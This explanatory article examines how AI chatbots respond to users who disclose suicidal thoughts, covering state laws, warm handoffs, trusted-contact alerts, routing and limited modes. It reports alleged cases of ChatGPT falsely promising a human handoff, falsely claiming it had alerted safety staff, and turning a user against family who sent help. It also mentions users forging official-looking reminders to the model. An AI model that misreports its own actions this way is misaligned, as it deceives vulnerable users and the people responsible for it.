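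The two results may differ because Koko asked only the intervention group about using the services, whereas the Dutch website asked both groups why they might not want to talk. Asking the question may have produced most of the effect in Koko's trial, with the reassurance adding little. Jaroszewski and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the question and the reassurance, but they found that people who explored more reasons were no more likely to use a service.

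About a third of each Dutch group clicked through, far more than the usual 10% or less. Even if everyone who dropped out is counted as not clicking, the shares are 20% and 24%. The participants had volunteered for a study, so they may have been more willing to click than other visitors. But the last screen also had just two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and such a simple choice may prompt more clicks than a persuasive paragraph.

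Coppersmith and colleagues tested ResourceBot, without a control group, on 74 US adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Participants received six short surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, ResourceBot asked about their distress, offered services to call or text, and responded to their reasons for not using them. It ran at most once a day per person and 221 times in total for 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. In follow-up surveys an hour later, none of them reported using a crisis service. In the separate daily surveys, three participants reported using some form of help, and one of the three had called a crisis line.

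In 46% of the follow-up surveys, people said they hadn't thought the services would help, and in 42% they said they had handled it on their own. Some of the doubts came from experience, as 25 of the 74 people had called a crisis line before and rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average, far below the ratings callers to 988 gave in Gould's interviews. The threshold was also low, so some of those who said they had coped may have been right. With about 35 people, a true rate of up to 8% could still produce a zero by chance. Even so, the study shows that people can engage with a message almost every time and still not call, so a company can't treat views or taps as proof that anyone got help.

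Another trial might have helped settle the matter. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* was meant to test the same kind of message on a social network for US service members and veterans, but the researchers stopped it because too few people joined.

These studies leave the main question open, but they support some design choices. The text option should come first, because ResourceBot's users chose services to text 81 times and services to call 19 times, and Koko's users reported using a crisis text line about three times as often as a suicide hotline. The banner should also offer more than a helpline. Coppersmith and colleagues suggest adding coping skills from safety planning, and a prompt to contact a friend or a doctor would match what most people already do. Finally, a banner that replaces the reply takes away what the man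 is most likely to want, since he is already chatting and more than half of the reluctant Koko users just wanted to chat.

### What California and New York require

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*) and California's on 1 January 2026 (Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). The two states' crisis rules are in *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) and *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025).

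| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs | AI companions that simulate a human relationship in sustained, personalised conversations |
| Crisis protocol | Must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
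| Message to the user | Referral to a crisis service when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service when the system detects such an expression |
| Publication | Details of the protocol on the operator's website, and yearly reports to the state from July 2027 | None in the section on crisis protocols |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

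California also requires a scripted message that doesn't depend on a safety monitor firing. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the operator must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

It's unclear which general-purpose assistants California's law covers. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. An assistant that first helps a man with his CV and later becomes his confidant doesn't fit easily into that exemption.

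Neither state sets a threshold, an acceptable number of missed cases, or a time limit for showing the message. Neither requires the helpline to serve the user's country or specifies whether the conversation should continue. An operator could show the required referral and then either lock the chat or let a companion continue a romantic role-play. New York also requires operators to make reasonable efforts at "addressing" suicidal thoughts. A court could decide that this requires more than a notice, but the statutory section doesn't define the word.

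California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" without naming any. The established clinical scales depend on a person's answers to direct questions, but a classifier works only from what the conversation already contains.

The yearly reports will contain less than legislators first proposed. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to submit to independent audits and to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Under the final law, they report their protocols and the number of referral notices they issued. That number rises when more users are in danger, but also when a developer lowers the threshold, and it doesn't show whether anyone called. The law also bars operators from including anything else in the report, so a company that knows how many people tapped the button,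 and how many dismissed the banner and kept typing, could only publish those figures separately.

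## Handing the person to a human

If the assistant only shows a banner, the man has to make the call himself and explain everything again to a stranger. A warm handoff, in which the assistant stays until someone answers, can spare him both.

### A warm handoff, step by step

Suppose the assistant has asked the man what he meant, and he has answered that he has been thinking about suicide but has no plan. A complete handoff would go like this:

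1. The assistant tells him what it proposes and why. It names the service, estimates the wait, and explains when a counsellor might send emergency services.
2. It asks whether he wants this. If he declines, it keeps talking to him and doesn't connect him anyway.
3. It drafts a summary for the counsellor and shows it to him: "He lost his job in the spring and is worried about the mortgage. He hasn't told his father. He has had thoughts of suicide, without a plan." He can correct it, or take out the line about his father.
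4. It stays with him while he waits, and tells him if the queue is longer than expected.
5. It steps back once a counsellor has written to him and he has replied.
6. If nobody answers in the time it promised, it admits this, offers another service, and picks up the conversation where they left it.

Asking for consent also gives the assistant a second check on the alarm. A person who was only exaggerating will probably decline, which leaves the counsellor free for someone else. If the person accepts, the summary saves them from telling their story twice. But a language model can get details wrong, and a counsellor who has read an alarming summary may be slow to notice that the person has calmed down, so the person should see the summary before the counsellor does.

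The last two steps need software that tracks whether a human has joined. A developer can record each handoff as offered, accepted, waiting, connected or failed, and let the status change to "connected" only when the counsellor's own system confirms it. The model shouldn't be able to announce a connection by itself, because it can write that help is coming even when no one is there.

None of the products described so far does all of this. Even Anthropic's banner, which links to a live chat, is a cold handoff.

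### Who could receive him

| Recipient | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis counsellor | Talk to him now, ask about suicide and make a safety plan | Queues, and no knowledge of him without a summary |
| Company reviewer | Read the conversation and decide whether to alert someone | Usually never speaks to him |
| Trusted contact | Ring him, visit him and stay the night | May be asleep, unprepared, or the person he has quarrelled with |
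| Parent | Stay with a child and arrange care | May be a cause of the distress |
| Emergency services | Reach him in person | Need an address, and may frighten him |

A counsellor is the best choice for someone who is thinking about suicide and willing to talk, because counsellors are trained and on duty. A friend or relative can do more over the following week. Emergency services remain the last resort, as they are on crisis lines, and an assistant is badly placed to judge when someone needs them. A company reviewer can prevent some false alerts, but silently reading the person's messages gives them no human contact.

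### Trusted Contact and parental alerts

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, involves both a reviewer and someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* and its launch announcement describe the sequence of steps.

Suppose the man sets up the feature on a good day. He enters his sister's email address in the settings and, if he wants, her phone number. She receives an invitation, and the feature stays off unless she accepts within a week. She must be an adult, and he can name only one person. The feature works on personal accounts but not on shared business or university ones.

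Months later, he writes something that sets off the monitor. ChatGPT tells him that it may notify his sister and suggests ways he could start a conversation with her himself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they see a serious safety concern, his sister gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app. It says that he discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks her to check on him. It includes nothing he wrote and warns her that it may not reflect how he feels at that moment.

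OpenAI also promises that no reviewer will receive the conversation and nobody will notify his sister unless ChatGPT gives him this warning. This rule is valuable because he never has to wonder whether an alert went out without his knowledge. But he consented months earlier, perhaps in a different mood. OpenAI doesn't describe a button for stopping a particular alert, although he can remove his sister as a contact at any time.

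OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, but that target covers only the review. If the reviewers take 50 minutes, and his sister sees the text 10 minutes later and drives for 20, she arrives 80 minutes after the alarm. If the text arrives at three in the morning, she may not see it until breakfast. An hour is quick for a careful human review, and it is soon enough for someone who has been getting worse over several days but too slow for someone who may act within minutes. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service. The warning reaches the man sooner, during the conversation, and may prompt him to ring his sister before any reviewer has opened the case.

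The feature can help only people who have turned it on. In September 2026, Chatterjee reported that setting it up could be a challenge for someone in crisis (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Neither the announcement nor the help page gives figures on how many users have named a contact, how many alerts have gone out, how many were mistaken, or how often reviewers meet the one-hour target. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the feature works.

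OpenAI's limit of one contact may matter more than it seems, because that person may be involved in the crisis. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. In 40% of the accounts, the trigger was trouble with another person, often someone the writer would normally have relied on. One writer had no support except a boyfriend, and the trouble was with him. Alerting him that night could have made things worse. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting users name two or three people and choose among them when the warning appears.

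Trusted Contact grew out of a similar feature for teenagers. A parent who links accounts with a teenager receives an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. An adult's trusted contact never sees the chat. According to Consumer Reports, parents with linked accounts can't see the teenager's conversations either, unless something the teenager writes triggers a safety notification.

Parents can usually do more than a friend can, because they live in the same house and can remove dangerous things, sit up all night and call a doctor in the morning. But a teenager has less choice about who receives the alert. One of the adults in Ajmani and colleagues' study was in distress over being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among hostile people. If a teenager in that position sets off an alert, even a message without details will lead a parent to ask what is wrong. Before writing to the parent,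 reviewers should check whether the conversation describes violence or rejection at home. If it does, they need someone else to contact.

### The Shamblin lawsuit and the human who never came

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate, died by suicide in Texas in July 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, and the *Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out their allegations.

They allege that on 4 July, after weeks of conversations about suicide, ChatGPT wrote that it was "letting a human take over from here" and that this person had training. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, it allegedly replied that it couldn't, that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy, and then encouraged him to keep talking to it. According to the lawyers, the same promise of a human appeared five times on the night he died. Only one of those messages mentioned 988, and nobody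 was notified.

*When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists the false handoff among the grounds for the parents' claim that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged the suicide. The case is in the same coordinated California proceeding as other lawsuits against the company, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family. The allegations remain unproven.

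It isn't clear where the message came from. ChatGPT's alleged explanation points to a scripted fallback, but language models give unreliable accounts of how their own software works, and the model may have made up the message itself. If it was a script, somebody approved a promise of something the product couldn't do, and deleting the sentence would solve the problem. If the model wrote it, OpenAI would need to train the model not to make such claims and have software block any that get through.

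In a similar case, Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* reports that Allan Brooks, who was recovering from a delusion about a mathematical discovery, told ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI's safety staff. ChatGPT allegedly claimed to have alerted them, though it had no means of doing so.

A false handoff is worse than no offer. Someone who believes a counsellor is about to join has a reason to wait instead of calling anyone else. When nobody comes, he may assume the next offer is false too. If the lawyers are right, Shamblin had learned three weeks before his death that the message meant nothing.

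The case also shows why a one-hour review needs to start early. Trusted Contact didn't exist in 2025, but the last conversation allegedly ran for more than four and a half hours, and he had stated his intention near the beginning. A review that started then could have ended with hours to spare. The promises of a human allegedly came only in about the last quarter of an hour, far too late for a one-hour review. A slow handoff can still save someone if the monitor fires early, so the company should start it at the first clear statement of intent and not wait for certainty.

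His parents had already asked the police to check on him once, in June, after his phone had not moved for days. The officers broke down his door and found him at his computer in noise-cancelling headphones. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT then described his parents' concern as "violating" and told him that he didn't owe them a quick reply. He spoke to his parents while the police were there, and that was the last time they heard his voice. An assistant can undo whatever a police visit achieves if it turns someone against the people who sent help. After such a visit, the assistant should help him answer his parents, even if he is angry with them.

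### The Doe lawsuit and the restored account

A company reviewer can also make the wrong decision. In a *Complaint* (2026) that Edelson PC filed in April, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI restored her ex-boyfriend's account when he was dangerous. The 53-year-old entrepreneur had come to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegation that he used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

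The alleged sequence began around 28 August 2025, when OpenAI closed his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company rejected the appeal the same day after what it called a careful review. The next day it apologised for closing the account by mistake and restored his access. He then complained that his paid subscription was missing, and staff asked him for a screen recording. He replied that he needed help very fast and asked them to phone him. The lawyers allege that OpenAI treated the matter as an ordinary account problem and gave him the subscription back.

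In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she allegedly heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

The evidence about the reviewer is weaker than the lawyers' summary suggests. Doe can't see his chat logs, and she knows about the decisions from emails he copied her on. The email restoring the account doesn't mention who made the decision or why. The lawyers write that the account the reviewer examined contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe's evidence for that title is a screenshot from around 25 September, four weeks after the decision, so the reviewer may never have had the chance to see that conversation.

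Even so, the case shows how a reviewer can answer too narrow a question. A reviewer deciding whether an account broke the rules on weapons can only close or restore it. The reviewer could have been right that this man wasn't building a weapon and still have missed that he was losing touch with reality. Closing the account would have stopped the reports but wouldn't have got him any care. Reviewers need more options, such as restoring access in limited mode, passing the case to a colleague with clinical training, or contacting the person. They also need to hear from outsiders like Doe, who knew things that no monitor could find in a chat log and offered to provide documents immediately.

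### Whether enough humans exist

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, closed a helpline that staff and volunteers had run for more than twenty years. Its managers said that more callers were in crisis, waits were long, and the charity worried about its legal liability. Staff had recently voted to form a union, and some saw the closure as retaliation. The charity continued to offer Tessa, a chatbot that researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders, not to replace a helpline. At the end of May it took Tessa offline too, after users reported that it had given them dieting advice that can make an eating disorder worse. The researchers had written Tessa's original replies in advance, but the company running it had since added generative AI.

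The charity had reduced its human service before anyone had shown that the remaining tool was safe for the same people. An assistant that referred users to that helpline would also have needed a new number at short notice. A handoff can help only as much as the service that receives it, and that service may be short of money and staff.

A simple calculation gives the scale. Suppose a million people a week need to talk to someone, which is somewhat below the earlier estimate of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose each conversation lasts 30 minutes, and each responder spends 30 hours a week in conversations:

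1,000,000 × 0.5 hours = 500,000 hours a week

500,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 17,000 responders

On average, about 3,000 conversations would be under way at any moment, with many more at busy times. By comparison, the 988 Lifeline has averaged somewhat over 100,000 contacts a week. The million people are spread around the world, so they wouldn't all call an American line, but they would need responders in many languages.

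The number of responders needed depends heavily on who gets the offer and how many accept. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure of 1.35 million people a week, which would require 22,500 responders. If every alarm led to a conversation, including the false ones, the ten million alarms a week estimated earlier would require about 170,000. If only a fifth of the million accepted, around 3,300 would be enough. That is a large workforce, but a possible one for an industry of this size.

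Companies can't put everyone who sets off a monitor in touch with a counsellor, and most of those people wouldn't want it. The assistant can ask what the person meant and offer a counsellor if they confirm they are thinking about suicide. A company that sends these people to publicly funded crisis lines should help pay for the counsellors, or it will lengthen the queue for everyone else who calls.

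### Whether people want a human

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts or wished to be dead in the past year. Participants imagined someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about suicide and that part of them wanted to do it. They then ranked six responses:

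- Show standard crisis resources immediately.
- Acknowledge what the person said, then show standard resources.
- Connect the person to a human immediately.
- Ask a few questions about safety, then give tailored resources.
- Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay present while offering options.
- Continue, and give resources only if the person asks or is clearly in immediate danger.

Respondents ranked acknowledging the person and then showing resources first overall. They were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. A product that always connects people immediately, or never does, would therefore go against the strong preferences of more than a fifth of such users.

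The researchers also calculated a score for each participant by subtracting the average rank of the first three responses from that of the last three. The score ranges from −3 to +3, and a positive score means that the participant preferred resources or a handoff to continued conversation. This preference was weakest among the people most likely to need escalation. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk.

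A score of +0.07 is almost exactly neutral, so it doesn't show that participants rejected escalation. Two of the three responses on the escalation side only show crisis resources, so the fall may reflect boredom with helpline numbers more than reluctance to meet a human. Participants were also judging an imagined disclosure by someone else, probably while calm. The survey is good evidence against giving everyone the same response, but it doesn't show what would keep people safest.

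Their reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain the reluctance. The most common, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. The man's sentence expresses the same feeling, so the thought that set off the tripwire may also stop him from agreeing to talk to a human. Another 21.3% feared what would happen if they told a professional. One participant had a husband with Alzheimer's disease who would have nobody to look after him if the participant went into hospital. A handoff would go better if the assistant first asked what worried the person about it. It could then explain what a counsellor would and wouldn't do.

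### The assistant as a bridge to people

An assistant can help someone reach a human without making the connection itself. Of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' study, 60% described taking a positive step after the conversation, with 22% doing a coping exercise, 20% seeking professional care, and 18% talking to a friend, relative or other peer. One person used the chatbot to get through the night and called a therapist in the morning. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one, and one person found the repetition so frustrating that it added to their distress.

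These people had volunteered to describe one memorable conversation, and 79% were satisfied with it, so others may have had worse experiences. Only four described active suicidal thoughts. The study also had no comparison group, and some participants would have called a friend anyway.

The survey of 202 people also supports this. Participants whose chatbots had more often suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, and the odds about doubled with each step up the frequency scale. Suggestions of professional or crisis support, which 89% had received, showed no detectable link to contacting either a professional or a trusted person. But people with supportive friends may be more likely both to receive a suggestion to contact someone they know and to follow it. A suggestion to ring a friend also doesn't help the 40% of participants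 who said they used AI partly because they had nobody they trusted.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who described how a chatbot could prepare someone for human contact in small steps. It could ask who in their life might be supportive, whether they could see somebody tomorrow, and what they would want to say. From these accounts, the researchers define a responsible crisis response as one that makes the person readier to take a helpful step and less likely to take a harmful one. By that standard, the conversation can help the man even if he doesn't accept a counsellor tonight. For example, he could draft a text to his sister with the assistant and be readier to contact her, even if he decides not to send it yet.

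Preparation suits someone who is distressed but safe for the night, but it can become an excuse for not getting help in time when someone intends to act soon. NPR quotes Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that such a person needs to be connected to a human trained to assess risk.

### Privacy, and the deaths that only a chatbot could have foreseen

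Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT persona that she used as a therapist. NPR, which has seen the log, reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people.

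In a case like this, nobody else can raise the alarm. A human therapist who heard what the user told ChatGPT would have had to consider breaking confidentiality, and her family couldn't act because they didn't know. This is the best argument for alerts that don't require the user's agreement.

The best argument against them is that people may stop confiding. Suppose that a private conversation leads a fraction *b* of people at risk to safety, and that an alert would save a further fraction *a*. If compulsory alerts drive away a fraction *d*, and those people get no benefit at all, then alerts do more good overall only when:

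(1 − *d*)(*a* + *b*) > *b*, which means *d* < *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With invented values of 10% for *a* and 20% for *b*, compulsory alerts would be worthwhile only if they drove away fewer than a third of these people. If private conversations helped 40%, the limit would fall to a fifth. The formula leaves out the harm from false alerts, which would lower the limit further. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The fear of consequences reported in the survey, and the 43% of reluctant Koko users who didn't want anyone to call the police, suggest that *d* could be large.

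News reports can't settle the question either, because journalists and lawyers mostly hear about people who died after confiding in a chatbot. They rarely hear about someone who confided in one because it was private, felt better, and told a friend a week later, or about someone who typed nothing because they feared an alert.

An opt-in feature such as Trusted Contact avoids most of the deterrence, but people who hide their thoughts from everyone are probably the least likely to turn it on. OpenAI could reach more of them by offering the feature to every adult when they open an account, before they have such thoughts to hide. That is a better default than compulsory alerts while *d* is unknown and most alarms are false. If a user has never set it up, the assistant can still ask for a contact during the conversation. Even if the man never opens the settings page, he could give his sister's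 name tonight and agree to let the assistant help him write to her.

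## Continuing the conversation with limits

If the man agrees to write to his sister, he is still in the conversation while he works out what to say, and he may stay much longer if he refuses. During this time, the assistant uses limited mode, in which it keeps talking to him without the functions that could hurt him.

Limited mode is modelled on graceful degradation, in which engineers decide in advance which functions a damaged system will give up, in what order, and which it must keep. A car that detects an engine fault may limit its speed but keep the brakes and steering working so the driver can reach a garage. An overloaded shopping site may drop its recommendations and then its customer reviews so that people can still pay.

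When a safety monitor fires, either the user's state has changed or the developer's estimate of the danger they are in has changed, though the chatbot's software may be working perfectly. The chatbot should therefore first give up the functions that could harm someone in that state, even if everyone else enjoys them.

### What goes off and what stays

| Function | In limited mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
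| Information about methods | Off | It could help someone act, even if the question looks purely factual |
| Role-play | Off | A character may encourage what the assistant would refuse to encourage |
| Romantic persona | Off | It gives the person a reason to choose the software over people |
| Elaborating a delusion | Off | Each added detail can make the belief more convincing |
| Listening | On | The person may have told nobody else |
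| Direct questions about safety | On | The answers show whether the alarm was right and how urgent it is |
| Safety planning | On | The person can use the plan after closing the app |
| Referral | On | A human can do things that software can't |

Several of these limits appear in Claude's system prompt, the instructions Anthropic places before every conversation in its consumer apps. Under *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), if someone mentions distress and asks for information they could use to hurt themselves, Claude should withhold it and respond to the distress. When helping with a safety plan, Claude must not name methods of self-harm, even to suggest what to put out of reach. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation.

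The limits should normally last for the rest of the conversation, because a limit that lapses at the next calm message is easy to get around, on purpose or by accident. Developers should require more evidence to leave limited mode than to enter it. If the man explains that he only meant he should move out of his father's house, the assistant can go back to his CV and restore most functions, but it should still be cautious about answering a question about methods that evening.

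The assistant should also keep helping with ordinary tasks. The mortgage is one reason the man feels like a burden, and help writing a letter to ask the bank for more time may do him more good than more sympathy. Limiting the assistant to crisis talk will also annoy the many people the monitor flagged by mistake.

The order in which limits are added matters if the conversation gets worse. The assistant could first pause the role-play, then hand over to a safer model, and then limit the conversation to immediate safety and reaching a human. If the safer model also gives bad replies, the banner and its phone number should be the last things left on the screen.

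### Three ways to build it

The simplest method is to insert a notice into the model's input. When the monitor fires, the software adds an instruction such as "The user may be thinking about suicide. Pause any role-play and ask about safety." The same model replies, so it keeps its tone and still has everything the user has told it. Anthropic has a system for this, since it tells Claude in its prompt to expect reminders when a classifier fires. The prompt lists reminder types for matters such as images, cyber security and long conversations, but no type's name refers to suicide or distress.

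Some evidence suggests that instructions of this kind work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new models had become somewhat worse at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed the problem. The prompt doesn't apply to other companies' products built on Claude, so those companies would have needed their own fix. OpenAI tested whether adding safety summaries to the context made ordinary chats worse, and users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

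A model can ignore a notice or give it too much weight. *The Long Conversation Problem*, a hostile blog post and therefore weak evidence, reports complaints that long chats with Claude turned into discussions of the reminders. Users can also forge a notice by typing something that looks official. To counter this, Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions, so a message that claims to deserves suspicion.

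A developer can instead switch to another model. This helps most when the first model causes the problem, for instance by flattering users or staying in character too readily. The new model can read the same conversation, but it may write quite differently, and the man may notice.

The third method is a filter that checks each draft and blocks dangerous ones. It can catch a bad reply from either model, but it can't take part in a conversation, so it can't provide limited mode by itself. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that a safety filter blocked about 2% of the requests and returned only an error, which they call "a maximally bare refusal". A better filter would send the draft back to the model to rewrite, and show a scripted message only if the second draft also failed.

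These methods work best together. The notice can handle most alarms, the switch can replace models that respond badly to distress, and the filter can check what the chosen model writes.

### OpenAI's router

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon switch some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and the company's tests had shown that they applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

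By the end of the month, the router was in testing. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the router could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router decided message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics went well beyond the acute distress in the original announcement.

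Many users were angry, especially those who paid for access to a particular model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Users couldn't turn the router off or easily tell when it had acted.

The complaint about choice is weaker than the complaint about secrecy. A person in crisis may prefer the model that agrees with them, so a safeguard that anyone can switch off would miss some of the people who need it. But a router that reacts to any emotional topic also overrides the choice of many people who are in no danger, which is hard to justify. Secrecy is even harder to justify, because telling people they were rerouted takes little effort. *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes company text describing a note that sometimes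 appears under a rerouted reply to show that ChatGPT used GPT-5.

Anthropic had a similar argument with its users over misuse in 2026. Claude Fable 5 passes some risky requests, such as those about cyber security, to a less capable model. For requests about building frontier AI, the company at first limited Claude's effectiveness without telling the user. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after an outcry and made the fallback visible.

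According to TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations*, OpenAI later updated the faster GPT-5 Instant to handle distress and began routing sensitive parts of conversations there instead. OpenAI's May 2026 account of how ChatGPT handles risk describes training and safety summaries but doesn't mention the router, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT still depends on the router.

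Switching message by message can bring the original model back too soon. Suppose the man's sentence about his family goes to the safer model, and he then writes, "Anyway, back to the mortgage." If the router classifies that message as harmless, the original model takes over when someone should be asking what he meant. The router uses the context of the conversation, which may prevent this, but keeping the safer model for at least several turns would be more reliable.

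### When a familiar voice changes

In February 2023, the companion app Replika suddenly stopped its characters from taking part in erotic role-play. Users described partners who had turned cold or no longer seemed like the same person, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide prevention resources. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the episode in a working paper, *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. They found that many users felt their companion no longer had the same identity. Users who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. The researchers' experiments also supported the explanation that the perceived change in identity caused these reactions.

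The comparison with limited mode is imperfect, because Replika removed a valued feature from everyone with no end date, whereas limited mode affects one conversation temporarily. But the Replika case suggests that people can experience a change in an app's manner as a loss, even if it still answers every message. A companion that pauses a romance should keep its name, its memory of the user and its ordinary warmth. It should also explain the change, for example by saying, "I'm stepping out of the story for now, because what you just wrote sounded real." If the character has been encouraging self-harm, though, the developer should remove it completely and accept that the user may grieve.

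### Partial help against flat refusal

Limited mode often means answering part of a request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to this. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each participant was given a question and told to imagine a motive for asking it. One question, for example, asked for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to offend people. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, "partial compliance" or a full answer.

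Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Their next choice was partial compliance, which gave general information without usable detail. Compared with full answers, it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive participants were playing had almost no effect. Whether the reply matched their expectations mattered much more.

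Designers shouldn't copy partial compliance unchanged, because the researchers defined it as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't say the chatbot is refusing. If the man asked a dangerous question and got a vague answer, he might think the assistant had misunderstood and ask again. The assistant should say that it won't discuss that part, then help with the rest. Users may approve of this less, since redirection, the reply closest to it, scored worse than partial compliance. But the same participants also preferred a chatbot that helped with malicious requests, so their approval is a poor measure of safety.

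The study also provides little evidence about people in distress. Participants were role-playing and read single prewritten replies, without first confiding in the chatbot at length, and the questions covered topics such as offensive language, false information and privacy. The study does support avoiding flat refusals in general, and OpenAI's safe-completion training follows similar reasoning.

### The Compassionate Completion Standard

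Ni and Yang propose a fuller protocol as their remedy for abrupt refusal secondary harm. It begins before any alarm and has ten steps:

| Step | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Disclosure in advance | When someone starts seeking emotional support, explains that it is an AI with safety rules and will say so if one applies |
| Detect and hold | Flags the risk internally, slows the conversation down and doesn't stop it |
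| Validate | Tells the person that their feelings make sense |
| Explain the rule | States in plain words that a safety rule may limit the topic, and asks how that feels |
| Decide together | Offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a friend or a helpline call |
| Match the feeling | Acknowledges how strong the emotion is, in a steady tone |
| Own the limit | Explains that the limit comes from its design and isn't the person's fault |
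| Plan the next step | Helps prepare what to say to someone, or continues the exercise |
| Check agreement | Asks whether the plan works and what to change |
| Leave a way back | Sums up what the person has done and how the conversation can resume |

Ni and Yang call the planning step a warm handoff, although no human has to join the conversation. They adapted the sequence from how therapists repair a damaged relationship with a client, and from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

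The advance explanation is a good idea because the man would know a rule existed before he ran into it. Taking responsibility for the limit should also help people like the woman in Tang and colleagues' interviews, who felt ashamed after a refusal. But no step has the assistant ask directly about suicide. An assistant could follow the whole table, help the man breathe slowly and draft a text, and never learn that he meant to die that night. Someone in acute danger also can't wait until step eight while the assistant explains its own rules at length.

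Nobody has tested the standard, so developers can use individual steps but have no evidence that the sequence works. Ni and Yang call for randomised trials and ask whether the compassionate steps would prolong high-risk conversations and make them less safe as they go on. Ni also founded a company that works on AI in education and mental health, though Ni and Yang state that the proposal promotes no product.

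### Six messages about suicide

Limited mode might handle the man's conversation like this, over three messages from him and three from the assistant.

A user getting help with his CV writes that they'd all be better off without him. The assistant answers, "I'm going to leave the CV for now, because that last sentence worries me. Are you having thoughts of ending your life? We can keep talking either way." The assistant explains why it is changing the subject. It asks about suicide directly because he could answer a softer question, such as whether he is feeling low, without saying whether he is suicidal. It also lets him know that an honest answer won't end the conversation.

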